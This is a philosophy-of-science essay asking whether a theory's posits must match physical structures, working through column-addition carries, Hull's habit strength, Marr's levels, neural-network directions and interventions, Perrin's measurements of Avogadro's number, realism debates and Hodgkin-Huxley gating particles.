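# Whether the Posits of a Theory Must Correspond to Physical Structures, from Atoms and Grammars to the Features of Neural Networks

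## The question and the terms it needs

Many scientific theories explain observations by assuming something that nobody has observed. Chemists assumed atoms long before any instrument could show one. Linguists assume rules of grammar inside speakers, psychologists assume beliefs and a general factor of intelligence, and researchers who study artificial neural networks explain a network's answers by "features" inside it. Philosophers and scientists have argued for well over a century about whether the things a theory assumes must match some identifiable part or causal structure of the physical system, or whether it is enough that the theory predicts well.

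Column addition is a small case of the same problem. A pupil, a pocket calculator and a lookup table (a stored list with an answer for every pair of numbers) all give 91 for 27 + 64. The schoolbook explanation is that 7 and 4 make 11, so you write 1 in the units column and carry one to the tens, where 2 + 6 + 1 makes 9. The carry explains why the tens digit is 9 and not 8, and it predicts that a pupil who forgets to carry will write 81. The question is whether each of the three contains a carry. The pupil may have pencilled a small 1 above the tens column, and the calculator may have a wire whose voltage represents the carried 1. For this sum, the table apparently has only an entry that pairs 27 and 64 with 91.

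The carry is a posit, meaning an entity, variable or rule that a theory assumes to explain observations. Calling something a posit leaves open whether it exists. Realism is the view that scientists should believe that the posits of a well-supported theory exist and behave as the theory describes. Instrumentalism is the view that posits are tools for prediction and that nobody needs to believe they exist.

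The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* divides realism into three commitments: the world that science investigates exists independently of anyone's mind, claims about unobservable things are literally true or false of that world, and our best theories give us knowledge of it. Instrumentalists differ over which of these they reject. In the traditional and strictest version, sentences about unobservable things have no literal meaning, so "the calculator carried a one" is a compact way of talking about which answers appear on the display. A milder instrumentalist accepts that the sentence is true or false but denies that good predictions are a reason to believe it. One can also be a realist about some posits and not others. For example, someone might believe in atoms, the case over which realists and instrumentalists developed many of their arguments, and still doubt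 that there is a carry in the calculator.

### Intervening variables and hypothetical constructs

Psychologists who studied learning in rats had their own version of the dispute. MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948) noticed that their colleagues used "intervening variable" and "hypothetical construct" interchangeably, and proposed a distinction that is still useful. An intervening variable only summarises a relation between observed quantities. In their example from physics, stating the electrical resistance of a wire means stating how many amperes a given number of volts will produce. To use a hypothetical construct, such as the electron, is to claim that something exists beyond the observations it summarises.

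Their example of an intervening variable in learning is habit strength, from the psychologist Clark Hull. Hull's equation, with one symbol changed for legibility, is

habit strength = M(1 − e⁻ᵏʷ) × e⁻ʲᵗ × e⁻ᵘˢ × (1 − e⁻ⁱᴺ)

N is the number of times the experimenter has rewarded the animal's response, w is the size of the reward, t is the delay before the reward, and s is the time between the signal and the response. The other letters are constants that the experimenter fits to the data. More and larger rewards raise habit strength towards a ceiling, and longer delays lower it. Other things equal, the measured strength of the response is proportional to habit strength.

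A person with a clock, a scale and a counter can measure everything in the equation except the constants. So asking whether habit strength exists is only asking whether responses depend on these four quantities in this way. If they do, it exists in what MacCorquodale and Meehl call a trivial sense. They also point out that the grouping is arbitrary. One could give the last bracket its own name, such as "cumulative reinforcement", or multiply some of the brackets together and name the product. They count 15 equivalent sets of intervening variables that someone could define this way. All of them make identical predictions, so convenience is the only reason to prefer one set.

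Hull's "fractional anticipatory goal response", by contrast, is a hypothetical construct. It is a faint, partial version of the response an animal makes at its goal, such as the movements of eating, which the animal supposedly makes before it gets there. Hull used the sensations these movements produce to explain later behaviour. The theory could yield every law of learning correctly and still be wrong about what the rat's muscles and nerves do, since some other internal process might yield the same laws. MacCorquodale and Meehl show the same gap in the physics of gases. From the hypothesis that a gas consists of small colliding particles, plus some simplifying assumptions, one can derive the law that pressure times volume stays constant at a fixed temperature, but one cannot derive the hypothesis from the law. They use the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's phrase "surplus meaning" for the content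 a hypothetical construct has beyond the laws it explains, and that content can be false even when the laws are true.

They therefore held that an intervening variable has to be convenient, while a hypothetical construct ought to be true, and at least compatible with what the next science down has already found. They worried that theorists move from one to the other without saying so. Freud's libido, for example, can start as a general name for a person's sexual needs, which is harmless, but a few chapters later it is described as flowing, being dammed up and returning to earlier channels, although the nervous system has no pipes for it to flow through. They thought it would be enough if some process in the nervous system turned out to have the same pattern of relations as the theory's libido, even if nothing literally flowed.

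The carry can be either an intervening variable or a hypothetical construct, and much of the puzzle comes from not saying which. If we define c as 1 when the units digits of a sum add up to ten or more, and as 0 otherwise, then the tens digit of 27 + 64 is the last digit of 2 + 6 + c. Here c is an intervening variable. Anyone can work it out from the digits in the question, and this description is as true of the lookup table as of the pupil. The carry is a hypothetical construct if we claim that the device has an internal state which differs between 27 + 64 and 21 + 64, and that the tens digit depends on this state. That claim can be false of a device that never gives a wrong answer.

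### Three things "corresponds to a physical structure" can demand

Claims about how a posit corresponds to the inside of a system vary in strength. The weakest is that the posit exists in some form, so that some internal state varies with it. A stricter claim is that it occupies a distinct part, which someone could point to or take out. Another is that the system's causes run as the theory describes. For the carry, this means that the units digits bring it about and that it in turn changes the tens digit. Some of these claims can be true of a system while others are false, as four imaginary adding devices show.

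The first example is a calculator with a separate carry wire between its units circuit and its tens circuit. It meets every demand. Cutting the wire makes every sum that needs a carry from the units column exactly ten too low. This affects 4,500 of the 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, and the other 5,500 sums stay correct.

Now suppose a calculator has a single register for the sum of the units digits. For 27 + 64, the register holds 11. One circuit copies the last digit of the register into the answer, and another adds one to the tens if the register holds ten or more. No component is just for the carry, because the same register also supplies the units digit. Yet the carry exists and has the effect the schoolbook describes. If the 11 in the register is changed to 1, the device still writes 1 in the units column but returns 81 instead of 91.

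A third device looks up its answers in a table, and its maker has added a lamp that lights whenever the units digits add up to ten or more. The lamp is a distinct part and tracks the carry perfectly, but it is not connected to anything that produces the answer, so the device adds just as well without it. Someone who watched only the lamp would wrongly conclude that the device adds by carrying.

The plain lookup table is harder to classify. Corrupting its entry for 27 and 64 changes exactly one answer, whereas cutting the wire spoiled 4,500, so nothing in the table plays the causal role of a carry. Yet the carry arguably exists there "in some form", because the device has to register 27 and 64 to find the right line, and those two numbers determine whether a carry is due. If that is enough, any system that registers the question passes, and the requirement that the posit exist is too weak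 to be useful. A stronger requirement must demand more than that an observer could work out the posit's value from what is inside the system.

Philosophers of science disagree about what a good explanation requires. David Kaplan and Carl Craver argue in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (online 2022) that a mathematical model in neuroscience explains a phenomenon, rather than redescribing it, only if elements of the model plausibly map onto elements of the mechanism. Weiskopf (2020), in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, thinks this is too strict for psychology. In his example, a psychologist analyses a child's ability to do division into the abilities to copy numbers, multiply and add. These are abilities of the whole child, and the analysis does not require any part of the child to do the multiplying. The analysis can still be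 tested, because the psychologist needs separate evidence that the child has each ability.

Weiskopf does insist on causal structure. *Modeling and the autonomy of psychology* (Weiskopf 2014), a short essay on the same theme, discusses Alan Baddeley's model of working memory, the short-term store used to hold a phone number in mind. The model defines its several components, including a "phonological loop", by what they do. It matters that researchers can manipulate the components, detect them by several independent techniques, and derive a wide range of the phenomena from their operation, but not where the components sit in the brain or whether they sit in any one place.

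The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini replied underneath the essay that leaving out location is just one more abstraction, and that the result is still a model of a mechanism, only a sketchier one. Weiskopf answered that mechanists make the word "part" meaningless if they apply it to any smeared-out, irregular collection of matter. One commenter suspected that the dispute was partly over terminology, and the exchange seems to support this. Both men want the causes to be as the model describes. They disagree about whether something scattered should be called a component, which is a real but smaller question. The dispute continues, and Rumana (2025), in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, sides with Piccinini and Craver on abstraction but argues that functional analysis may still be a separate kind of explanation because it describes the structure of a task.

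### Marr's three levels

The vision scientist David Marr (1982) distinguished three levels of description, which help to say where a posit belongs: what a system computes and why, the procedure and notation it uses, and the material that carries the procedure out. His example is a supermarket cash register. At the top level it does addition, because the rules people accept for combining prices (buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference) define addition. At the middle level it adds the lowest digits first and carries when a column exceeds 9. At the bottom level it is wires and transistors. A physical system implements an algorithm when it carries that algorithm out, so a child with a pencil may implement the same algorithm as the register in quite different material. The lookup table agrees with them only at the top level. The carry is a posit of the middle level,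 and right answers alone cannot establish it. Errors are better evidence because, as Marr remarks, different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits.

### The vocabulary of neural networks

An artificial neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. A layer is a row of units, each holding one number. In the simplest kind of network, a unit's number comes from multiplying each number in the previous layer by a weight, adding the products and applying a fixed rule to the total, such as replacing anything negative with zero. The weights are the network's settings, and they stay the same whatever the input. A layer's activation is the list of numbers it produces for a given input, so it changes from one input to the next. Large language models are more complicated, but the terms mean the same there.

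A program sets a network's weights through training, which usually starts from random values. The program runs the network on an example, compares the output with the correct answer, and shifts each weight slightly in whichever direction reduces the error. It repeats this, often millions of times. The engineers choose the layers, the examples and the measure of error, which together fix what the network should compute, but they don't choose the procedure it uses. When a network has learned to return 91 for 27 + 64, it has met the requirement at Marr's top level, and someone still has to find out its procedure, which belongs to the middle level.

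A quantity inside a network need not have its own unit, just as the carry had no component of its own in the calculator with one register. Researchers therefore also look at directions. A direction is a weighted combination of a layer's units, treated as one quantity. If a layer has three units and its activation is (2, 5, 1), the direction with weights 0.6, 0.8 and 0 has the value 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 5 + 0 × 1, or 5.2. Researchers can also change this value. Adding (0.6, 0.8, 0) to the activation changes the first two units together, giving (2.6, 5.8, 1), and raises the value by exactly one, to 6.2.

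An intervention sets a part of a system to a chosen value to see what changes downstream. This is easy to do precisely in a network. The researcher runs the network on a question, stops at some layer, overwrites a unit or a direction, and lets the remaining layers finish. The weights don't change, so the network, unlike the calculator with the cut wire, is intact for the next trial. Reading a direction can only show that it varies with a posit, which was also true of the idle lamp. Whether trained networks have a direction for the carry must be settled by experiment. If a network does have one, setting it to zero while the network works on 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81.

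## Atoms and the dispute between realists and instrumentalists

In 1808 the English chemist John Dalton proposed that every element consists of atoms with a characteristic weight. His theory explained why elements combine in fixed proportions. One gram of hydrogen, for example, always combines with about eight grams of oxygen to form water. From this proportion, an oxygen atom weighs 8 times as much as a hydrogen atom if a water molecule has one atom of each, but 16 times as much if it has two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom. Chemists could measure only the proportion, so for a time choosing between 8 and 16 looked much like choosing how to group the terms in Hull's equation for habit strength.

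In 1811 Amedeo Avogadro suggested that equal volumes of gas at the same temperature and pressure contain equal numbers of molecules. With this assumption chemists could work out the ratios between atomic weights, but not the weight of any single atom. At the end of the century several eminent scientists still did not believe in atoms.

### Why Mach, Ostwald and Duhem held back

The Austrian physicist Ernst Mach thought that science should describe, as economically as possible, how observations depend on one another. In *The Science of Mechanics* (1883) he compared atoms to the auxiliary concepts of mathematics, which help people calculate but are not things to believe in. The French physicist Pierre Duhem held that a physical theory should summarise and classify experimental laws, and that claiming to know what lies behind those laws is metaphysics. The German chemist Wilhelm Ostwald wanted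 to build physics and chemistry on energy rather than atoms, and thought he could derive the laws of chemical combination without them.

Ostwald had no objection to unobservable things as such. In *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers*, Bas van Fraassen (2008) points out that Ostwald's programme introduced its own unobservable quantities, including new kinds of energy for particular cases. He thinks philosophers have read too much philosophy into the dispute. One of his examples is the chemist Jean-Baptiste Dumas, who said in 1836 that he would like to erase the word "atom" from science. Dumas's complaint was that his measurements of vapour densities gave inconsistent atomic weights. Although the remark sounds instrumentalist, in the sentence before it he had said that he took atoms to be groups of molecules.

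The kinetic theory, which treats a gas as many moving molecules, also made a false prediction. A gas takes more heat to warm by one degree if it can expand than if it is shut in a rigid container. According to the theory, the ratio of these two amounts is (n + 2)/n, where n is the number of independent ways a molecule can move. A smooth hard ball can move in three directions, which gives 5/3, or about 1.67. The measured ratio for air is about 1.4. If the molecules can also spin about three axes, n is 6 and the ratio is 1.33, which is too low. James Clerk Maxwell, one of the theory's founders, wrote in 1860 that the discrepancy overturned the whole hypothesis. Ludwig Boltzmann later got 1.4 by setting n at 5, but he had to assume that molecules do not vibrate, and nobody could reconcile this with mechanics. So a physicist of the 1890s could doubt atoms for good scientific reasons.

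### What Perrin measured

The theory lacked a reliable value for Avogadro's number, N, the number of molecules in 32 grams of oxygen, 2 grams of hydrogen, or the corresponding weight of any other substance. Dividing 32 grams by N gives the mass of an oxygen molecule.

The French physicist Jean Perrin used Brownian motion to determine N. The botanist Robert Brown had reported in 1827 that tiny particles in water never stop jiggling. In 1888 Louis-Georges Gouy ruled out the obvious causes. The motion continued at night in a country basement, far from traffic, and did not change when he cut the light a thousandfold. Neighbouring particles also moved independently, which they would not do in a current. Gouy concluded that the water's molecules were knocking the particles about.

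Perrin reasoned that if Gouy was right, the particles might behave like very large molecules, and a suspension of them should thin out with height as the atmosphere does. *Mouvement brownien et réalité moléculaire* (Perrin, 1909) describes how he tested this. He made tiny balls of gamboge, a yellow tree resin, sorted them by size in a centrifuge, and counted them under a microscope at heights of 5, 35, 65 and 95 thousandths of a millimetre. The counts, which covered 13,000 grains, were in the proportions 100, 47, 22.6 and 12. These are very close to 100, 48, 23 and 11.1, in which each number is the same fraction of the one before, as the theory requires.

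The rate of thinning gives N. Gravity pulls the grains down, and molecular collisions scatter them with an average energy proportional to RT/N, where R is the known gas constant and T the temperature. The balance between the two gives

ln(n₀/n) = N × w × h / RT

where n₀ and n are the counts at the lower and upper level, h is the height between them, and w is the weight of one grain in water. Perrin's grains had a radius of 0.212 thousandths of a millimetre and were denser than water by 0.2067 grams per cubic centimetre, so w was about 8.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ newtons. RT was about 2,437 joules. With the drop from 100 to 12 over 90 thousandths of a millimetre, N comes to about 7.1 × 10²³. Perrin's own figure was 7.05 × 10²³.

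Perrin could have got a very different value. The equation would have given zero if the grains had stayed evenly spread, and infinity if they had all sunk to the bottom. A much rougher method, based on the compressibility and viscosity of gases, had already suggested about 6 × 10²³. Perrin also repeated the count with other grains, whose masses differed by a factor of up to 40. The roughest series gave only a range of 5 to 8 × 10²³, but the other results lay between 6.5 and 7.5 × 10²³.

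Another test came from Albert Einstein, who in 1905 had worked out how far a grain should wander in a given time. In his formula, the average squared displacement along one direction is

(RT/N) × t / (3πaη)

where t is the time, a the radius of the grain and η the viscosity of the liquid. A grain should therefore wander twice as far in four minutes as in one. At first the evidence went against Einstein. Victor Henri filmed grains of rubber latex and found that they moved almost three times too far. Perrin recalls that French physicists at once decided that Einstein's theory was wrong or incomplete, though they kept the molecules, and it struck him how far his colleagues treated theories as instruments of discovery. His student Chaudesaigues then tracked grains of accurately known size, marking their positions every half minute, and the formula held. It gave N = 7.15 × 10²³.

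Perrin set these results beside values from quite different phenomena. These are some of them:

| What the experimenters studied | N, in units of 10²³ |
|---|---|
| Compressibility and viscosity of gases | 6 |
| Thinning of gamboge grains with height | 7.05 |
| Wandering of grains | 7.15 |
| Brightness of the blue sky | 3 to 15 |
| Charge on water droplets in a cloud | 6 to 9 |
| Total charge of the particles from radium | 6.2 |
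| Helium produced by radium | 7.1 |
| Infrared radiation from hot bodies | 6 to 8 |

The helium value comes from radioactive decay and involves no water or resin. Ernest Rutherford had counted the alpha particles that a gram of radium emits, partly by watching the flashes they make on a screen, and got 3.4 × 10¹⁰ per second. Each alpha particle becomes a helium atom. Radium that has accumulated its decay products emits four times as many, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ a day. James Dewar had measured the helium from such a sample at 0.37 cubic millimetres a day. The standard quantity of any gas contains N molecules and fills 22.4 litres. Scaling up from 0.37 cubic millimetres to 22.4 litres gives an N of 7.1 × 10²³.

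The modern value is 6.022 × 10²³, so Perrin's was about 17 per cent too high, and the close match between 7.05, 7.1 and 7.15 must be partly luck. Some of the other ranges are very wide. But if matter did not come in units of a definite size, there would be no reason for these methods to agree even roughly. By 1913 Perrin had 13 ways to calculate N. Ostwald changed his mind and accepted atoms. Duhem never did, nor did Mach, as far as his published work shows.

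### The no-miracles argument

Perrin noticed that his results could be stated without atoms. One law gives Avogadro's number, N, in terms of the behaviour of radium, and another gives it in terms of resin grains in water. Setting the two expressions equal eliminates N and leaves an equation between observable quantities. An instrumentalist could keep all such equations and say nothing about molecules. A realist will ask why the behaviour of radium should be related to that of resin grains.

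This is an instance of what philosophers call the no-miracles argument. Its name comes from a remark of Hilary Putnam's in 1975, which Stemeroff (2022) quotes, that on every view except realism it would take a "miracle" for science to succeed as it does. The reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some theories make many accurate predictions, including predictions about phenomena that nobody had in mind when devising them.
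2. If the things these theories posit did not exist, and nothing like them existed, this success would be an enormous coincidence.
3. If the theories are at least approximately true, the success is what one would expect, and one should prefer such an explanation to an enormous coincidence.
4. So one should believe that these theories are approximately true and that their posits exist.

Van Fraassen gave an evolutionary answer in 1980. Scientists throw out theories that predict badly, so naturally the ones still in use predict well. This explains why the surviving theories have a good record, but not why a particular theory goes on to predict something new correctly, such as the amount of helium that radium gives off.

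P. D. Magnus and Craig Callender made a different objection in 2004, that the argument ignores how many false theories there are. If there are many, success can be a poor sign of truth even if a false theory seldom succeeds. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 candidate theories are true, and that all 10 pass some test, along with 99 of the 990 false ones. Then only about 9 per cent of the theories that pass are true.

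If the 1,000 theories instead go through three such tests, and passing one makes a false theory no likelier to pass the next, about one false theory passes all three, along with the 10 true ones. Perrin's methods are not fully independent, since several assume that a grain and a molecule have the same average energy of motion, but counting alpha particles does not assume this. Nobody knows the real proportion of true theories, so this calculation cannot give a probability that atoms exist, but it shows why 13 rough methods can be better evidence than one precise method.

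### The pessimistic induction

Larry Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, used the history of science against the realist. His argument is usually called the pessimistic induction:

1. Many past theories made successful predictions.
2. By present standards, the central things they posited do not exist.
3. Present theories are successful in much the same way as those past theories were.
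4. So the central posits of many present theories probably do not exist either.

Some philosophers read Laudan more modestly, as offering counterexamples to the claim that a false theory's success would be a miracle. On either reading, his argument depends heavily on the examples, and two of them are very good.

Caloric was a weightless fluid that many scientists around 1800 identified with heat. Isaac Newton's formula for the speed of sound gives about 280 metres per second in freezing air, but the measured speed is about 331. Pierre-Simon Laplace used caloric to explain the gap. He proposed that a sound wave squeezes the air so quickly that hidden caloric comes out and warms it, which makes the air spring back harder. His correction multiplies Newton's figure by the square root of 1.4, which gives 331. The same ratio of 1.4 later posed a problem for the kinetic theory.

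The ether was the medium through which light waves supposedly travelled. Siméon Poisson worked out that Augustin Fresnel's wave theory implied a bright spot in the middle of a small disc's shadow. Poisson thought this absurd, but François Arago looked for the spot and found it. Physicists no longer believe in caloric or the ether.

Realists commonly reply that the discarded posits were not responsible for the theories' successes. Laplace's correction assumes that air warms when compressed quickly and has no time to lose the heat. That is still true, and the correction is still in use. The calculation does not depend on whether heat is a fluid. Kyle Stanford (2003) calls such victories Pyrrhic. We can now pick out the parts of the caloric theory that mattered because we know which parts survived, but the scientists of the time could not. Maxwell thought it obvious that light waves needed a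 medium. If he could not tell which parts of his theory to trust, a present-day physicist may not be able to either.

The induction is a serious difficulty for a realist who endorses successful theories in general, but it is weaker against atoms because it does not distinguish between kinds of success. Nobody had a dozen independent methods that agreed on the properties of the ether. When Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to measure the Earth's motion through it in 1887, they did not find the effect they expected.

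### Accepting atoms without believing in them

Van Fraassen's own position is called constructive empiricism. Unlike the strict instrumentalists, he takes talk of atoms literally, but he denies that a scientist has to believe in them. Alan Musgrave, in *The ‘Miracle Argument’ For Scientific Realism*, sums up the view as granting that some science might be true but denying that science seeks truth, or should. One can set out the reasoning as follows:

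1. A theory is empirically adequate if everything it implies about observable things and events is true, in the past and future as well as now.
2. Any observation that conflicts with a theory shows that it is not empirically adequate. Someone who also believes the theory's claims about unobservable things takes an extra risk of error, and no observation could test the extra belief by itself.
3. It is rational to decline a belief of that kind.
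4. So a scientist can rationally use atomic theory every day and remain undecided about atoms.

One common objection is that "observable" has no clear boundary. People see through spectacles, magnifying glasses and microscopes, and it is hard to say where seeing stops. The largest of Perrin's grains, for example, were visible in sunlight through a strong magnifying glass, yet they obeyed the laws of a gas. Van Fraassen can answer that a vague boundary still allows clear cases, and that atoms are clearly unobservable. It is also unclear why anyone should stop at empirical adequacy, which covers every observable event in the universe and so also goes far beyond the evidence. Van Fraassen admits this, and says that his dispute with realists is about the aim of science, not about whether unobservable things exist.

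The philosopher Penelope Maddy argued that Perrin's experiments are evidence against van Fraassen's view. She says atomic theory already fitted the observations before Perrin's work, but scientists gave it a higher status afterwards, so they must have wanted more than a good fit. Van Fraassen replies that the heat ratios show the theory did not fit the observations, and that Perrin took molecules for granted from the start, so he was not trying to prove that they exist.

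In van Fraassen's view, Perrin's achievement was to make the theory's quantities measurable. The kinetic theory gives the pressure and volume of a gas by the equation

pV = ⅓ × N × m × s²

where m is the mass of a molecule and s² the average of its squared speed. An experimenter can measure the left side, but the right side has three unknowns. For a century physicists added hypotheses that linked the unknowns to one another and to things they could measure, until one more measurement would fix them all. Perrin supplied it, using the further assumption that a resin grain behaves like a big molecule. Van Fraassen says that a good empirical theory must let people determine each of its important quantities in this way, and that different ways of doing so must agree.

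The procedure looks circular because the experimenter uses the theory to interpret the evidence for it. Van Fraassen, adapting an idea from Clark Glymour, answers that it must be possible for the measurements to contradict the theory. Suppose a theory claims that pressure times volume equals a constant times temperature. Readings of 2 for pressure, 3 for volume and 30 for temperature set the constant at 0.2. If the pressure is then 3 and the volume 1, the temperature has to be 15, and a reading of 11 would refute the theory.

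This seems right about much of the history, and it explains why physicists cared so much about N. It is less convincing as a reason to stop short of belief. Van Fraassen stresses that the different methods might have disagreed, since nature determines the result of a measurement. A realist will want to know why they agreed, and "because there are molecules" is a good answer. The constructive empiricist has no rival answer and has to say that none is needed. This position is consistent, but it means accepting the agreement between the values of N from resin and helium as an unexplained fact.

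### Believing part of a theory

Ian Hacking and John Worrall each tried to keep what is convincing in the no-miracles argument without believing whole theories. Hacking, in *Representing and Intervening* (1983), looked to experiments. A physicist had told him about a search for quarks, particles with a third of an electron's charge, which used a small ball of the metal niobium. The team changed the ball's charge by spraying it with electrons or with positrons, the electron's positively charged counterparts. Hacking concluded that whatever one can spray is real. In his view, electrons began as a hypothesis but stopped being hypothetical once people could rely on them to produce effects in something else.

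Two physicists can use the same electron gun while holding different theories of the electron, so Hacking's realism about electrons can survive a change of theory. Atoms pass his test easily. In 1990 Donald Eigler and Erhard Schweizer reported pushing 35 xenon atoms into place on a metal surface to spell "IBM".

Critics say that the manipulation test excludes too much and also lets in too much. It would exclude distant stars, which nobody can manipulate. It could also let in things that don't exist, because people can be wrong about what they are manipulating. A chemist of 1800 who heated a kettle would have said that he was putting caloric into it. Engineers also control "holes" in semiconductors, which are places where electrons are missing but which behave like positively charged particles. Philosophers disagree about whether a hole, which is a pattern in the behaviour of other things,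 counts as an entity in its own right.

Worrall started from the history. He describes Laudan as trying to turn the realist's argument on its head, and his answer was to look for what survives when a theory falls. His main example is Fresnel's equations for the light that a transparent surface reflects. For light that hits glass head-on, the reflected fraction is

((k − 1)/(k + 1))²

where k is the refractive index, which measures how strongly the glass slows light. For ordinary glass k is about 1.5, so the surface reflects 4 per cent. Fresnel derived his equations from vibrations in an elastic ether. In Maxwell's later theory light consists of changing electric and magnetic fields, and the same equations follow. Worrall concluded, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* quotes, that more carried over than successful predictions but less than Fresnel's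 full account of what light is. His structural realist believes in the relations that the equations describe and makes no claim to know what stands in those relations.

The Fresnel case is unusual, because old equations more often survive only as approximations, as Newton's laws do for speeds far below that of light. Stemeroff also notes that structural realists have to show that the surviving equations represent the world correctly, since scientists might keep old mathematics just for convenience. Max Newman objected in 1928 that if we say only that some things stand in a certain structure, we say little more than how many things there are.

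Perrin described molecules as hard elastic balls, and physicists gave up that picture within a few years. They kept his number of molecules in 32 grams of oxygen and his mass for each one, with only a correction to the figures. Structural realism does not describe this very well, because what survived includes a count of things. It fits better to say that Perrin was right that molecules exist and roughly right about how heavy they are, but wrong about what they are like inside.

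### What the atom case leaves open

Most people now have no more reason to doubt that atoms exist than to doubt the existence of distant mountains they have never visited. So a posit can begin as a convenience for calculation and become about as secure as things people observe. Anyone who argues that all unobservable posits must remain mere tools has to explain what is wrong with the evidence for atoms.

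The case of atoms is harder to apply to posits about behaviour. A gas consists of molecules, so a flask contains a definite number of them whether or not anyone counts, and different methods can converge on that number. A speaker does not consist of rules of grammar in this way, and it is not obvious that a person's head contains a definite number of beliefs. Even the carry had no part of its own in the calculator with a single register. Someone who wants evidence as good as Perrin's for such a posit first has to say which quantity the different methods should agree on.

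## The gating particles of the nerve cell

In 1952 the physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the electrical signal in a nerve fibre. One equation contains a fourth power, which makes sense if four particles in the fibre's membrane must all move before potassium can cross. Nobody had observed such particles, and Hodgkin and Huxley warned readers not to infer them from the success of the equations. Biologists later found that the potassium channel does have four moving parts, so in this case researchers can check whether different methods give the same number.

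### Holding the voltage still

A nerve fibre signals with an action potential, a brief pulse in the voltage across its membrane. At rest, the inside of the fibre is 60 to 70 millivolts negative relative to the outside. During the pulse, the voltage inside rises to about +35 millivolts and falls back within a few thousandths of a second. The fluid outside is rich in sodium ions and the fluid inside in potassium ions, both positively charged. The voltage rises when the membrane lets sodium in and falls when it lets potassium out.

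The difficulty is that the voltage across the membrane affects how easily ions cross, and the ions that cross change the voltage. Hodgkin and Huxley prevented this feedback with a voltage clamp, a circuit that moves the membrane to a chosen voltage and then supplies whatever current will keep it there. The size of that current shows how much current the ions carry. They worked on a giant nerve fibre of the squid, which is wide enough to hold a wire along its middle. To separate the two ions' currents, they repeated measurements in sea water that contained choline in place of sodium.

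They used the currents to calculate conductances, which measure how easily each ion crosses the membrane. When they raised the voltage and held it there, the potassium conductance hardly changed at first, then climbed and levelled off. The conductance began to fall as soon as they restored the resting voltage.

### Why a fourth power

Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A quantitative description of membrane current*, fitted this behaviour with two equations:

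potassium conductance = g × n⁴

dn/dt = α(1 − n) − βn

Here g is the maximum conductance, n is a number between 0 and 1, and dn/dt is the rate at which n changes. The rates α and β depend only on the voltage.

Suppose that potassium can cross at a given spot only when four particles are in the right position, and that the particles move independently. If each particle is in position with probability n, all four are in position with probability n⁴. When n is 0.5, the conductance is therefore 1/16 of its maximum. Particles out of position move in at the rate α, and particles in position move out at the rate β. At a fixed voltage, n settles at α/(α + β), where the two movements balance.

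In one fibre, a rise of 26 millivolts gave an α of 0.192 and a β of 0.072 per millisecond. As a result, n rose from its resting value of 0.315 and settled at about 0.73, a little over twice as high, while n⁴ rose from 0.01 to 0.28.

The particles also account for the delay. When n has risen from 0 to 0.1, only one spot in 10,000 is open. One particle is enough to close a spot, so when n has fallen from 1 to 0.9, about a third of the spots have closed.

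The sodium conductance rises faster, and it falls again even if the voltage stays high. Hodgkin and Huxley wrote it as its maximum value times m³h. The variable m behaves like n but changes more quickly, while h falls slowly when the voltage rises. If m reaches 0.9 while h is still 0.5, the conductance is 36 per cent of its maximum. If h then drops to 0.05 while m stays at 0.9, the conductance falls below 4 per cent. In the corresponding picture, sodium can cross when three activating particles are in position and a slower particle is not blocking the way.

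Hodgkin and Huxley fitted their equations to voltage-clamp records. Huxley then used a hand-cranked calculator to work out how a membrane should behave without the clamp. Without further adjustment, the equations gave the shape and height of the action potential, its threshold, and the period afterwards when the fibre is hard to excite. The calculated speed of the pulse along the fibre was 18.8 metres per second, and the measured speed was 21.2. One clear failure was that the calculated exchange of potassium in each pulse was too large.

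### The warning

Hodgkin and Huxley wrote that "the success of the equations is no evidence in favour of the mechanism" they had in mind, and that equations of a very different form would probably have done as well. Someone who accepts the no-miracles argument might disagree and believe in the particles, because the equations predicted things they were not designed to fit.

Hodgkin and Huxley were cautious about the physical interpretation because they had chosen their equations partly for simplicity. A fifth or sixth power of n might have matched the initial delay better, but they did not think the improvement worth the extra complication. For sodium, they could have used one variable with a more complicated equation, but they chose m and h because two simple variables were easier to apply. In MacCorquodale and Meehl's terms, n is an intervening variable if it only summarises how the conductance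 changes with voltage and time, and a hypothetical construct if it stands for the proportion of particles in position. The curve fitting did not support the claim that n stands for particles.

The experiments could still count against a mechanism. Hodgkin and Huxley first supposed that negatively charged molecules carry sodium across the membrane. After a rise in voltage, these carriers would have to move inwards before they could release any sodium, and this movement would produce a large outward current ahead of the inward one. Hodgkin and Huxley found no such current in their records, so they dropped that version of the theory.

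Gating particles should also produce a current, because moving charge is a current. Hodgkin and Huxley estimated their charge. If a gate carried a single charge, the sodium conductance could grow by at most a factor of e, about 2.7, for every 25 millivolts. They found that it could grow this much in only 4 millivolts, which requires about six charges. Yet they could not detect any current from the particles. They reasoned that if the particles existed, there must be relatively few gates, each passing many sodium ions.

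### What biologists found in the membrane

In 1973 Clay Armstrong and Francisco Bezanilla detected the missing current in squid fibres. They suppressed the flow of ions through the membrane and applied voltage steps of equal size in opposite directions. The membrane also charges like any capacitor, but this charging is equal and opposite for the two steps, so adding the records cancels it. The gates move when the voltage rises from rest but hardly move when it falls, so a small current remained, which physiologists call the gating current.

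A few years later Erwin Neher and Bert Sakmann developed a way to record from a patch of membrane so small that it may contain only one channel, a protein with a pore through which ions pass. Levy's *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?* describes recordings from sodium channels in rat muscle that Frederick Sigworth and Neher published in 1980. The current through one channel switches abruptly on and off at irregular moments. Adding several hundred such records produces a smooth curve like the one recorded from a whole cell.

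Shosaku Numa's group published the amino-acid sequence of a sodium channel in 1984. The channel is a single long chain with four similar sections. Each section contains a segment with a positively charged amino acid at about every third position, and this segment looked like a good candidate for the voltage sensor. In 1987 researchers sequenced a potassium channel gene from fruit flies and found that its protein resembles just one of these sections, so several copies have to join to make a channel. In 1991 Roderick MacKinnon mixed copies that bind a scorpion toxin with copies that do not, and used the current that remained after he added the toxin to calculate that each channel has four copies.

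X-ray structures later showed four copies of the channel's subunit around a central pore, each with its own voltage sensor. When experimenters replace some of the sensors' charged amino acids with neutral ones, the channel responds differently to voltage, which is evidence that the sensors help control that response.

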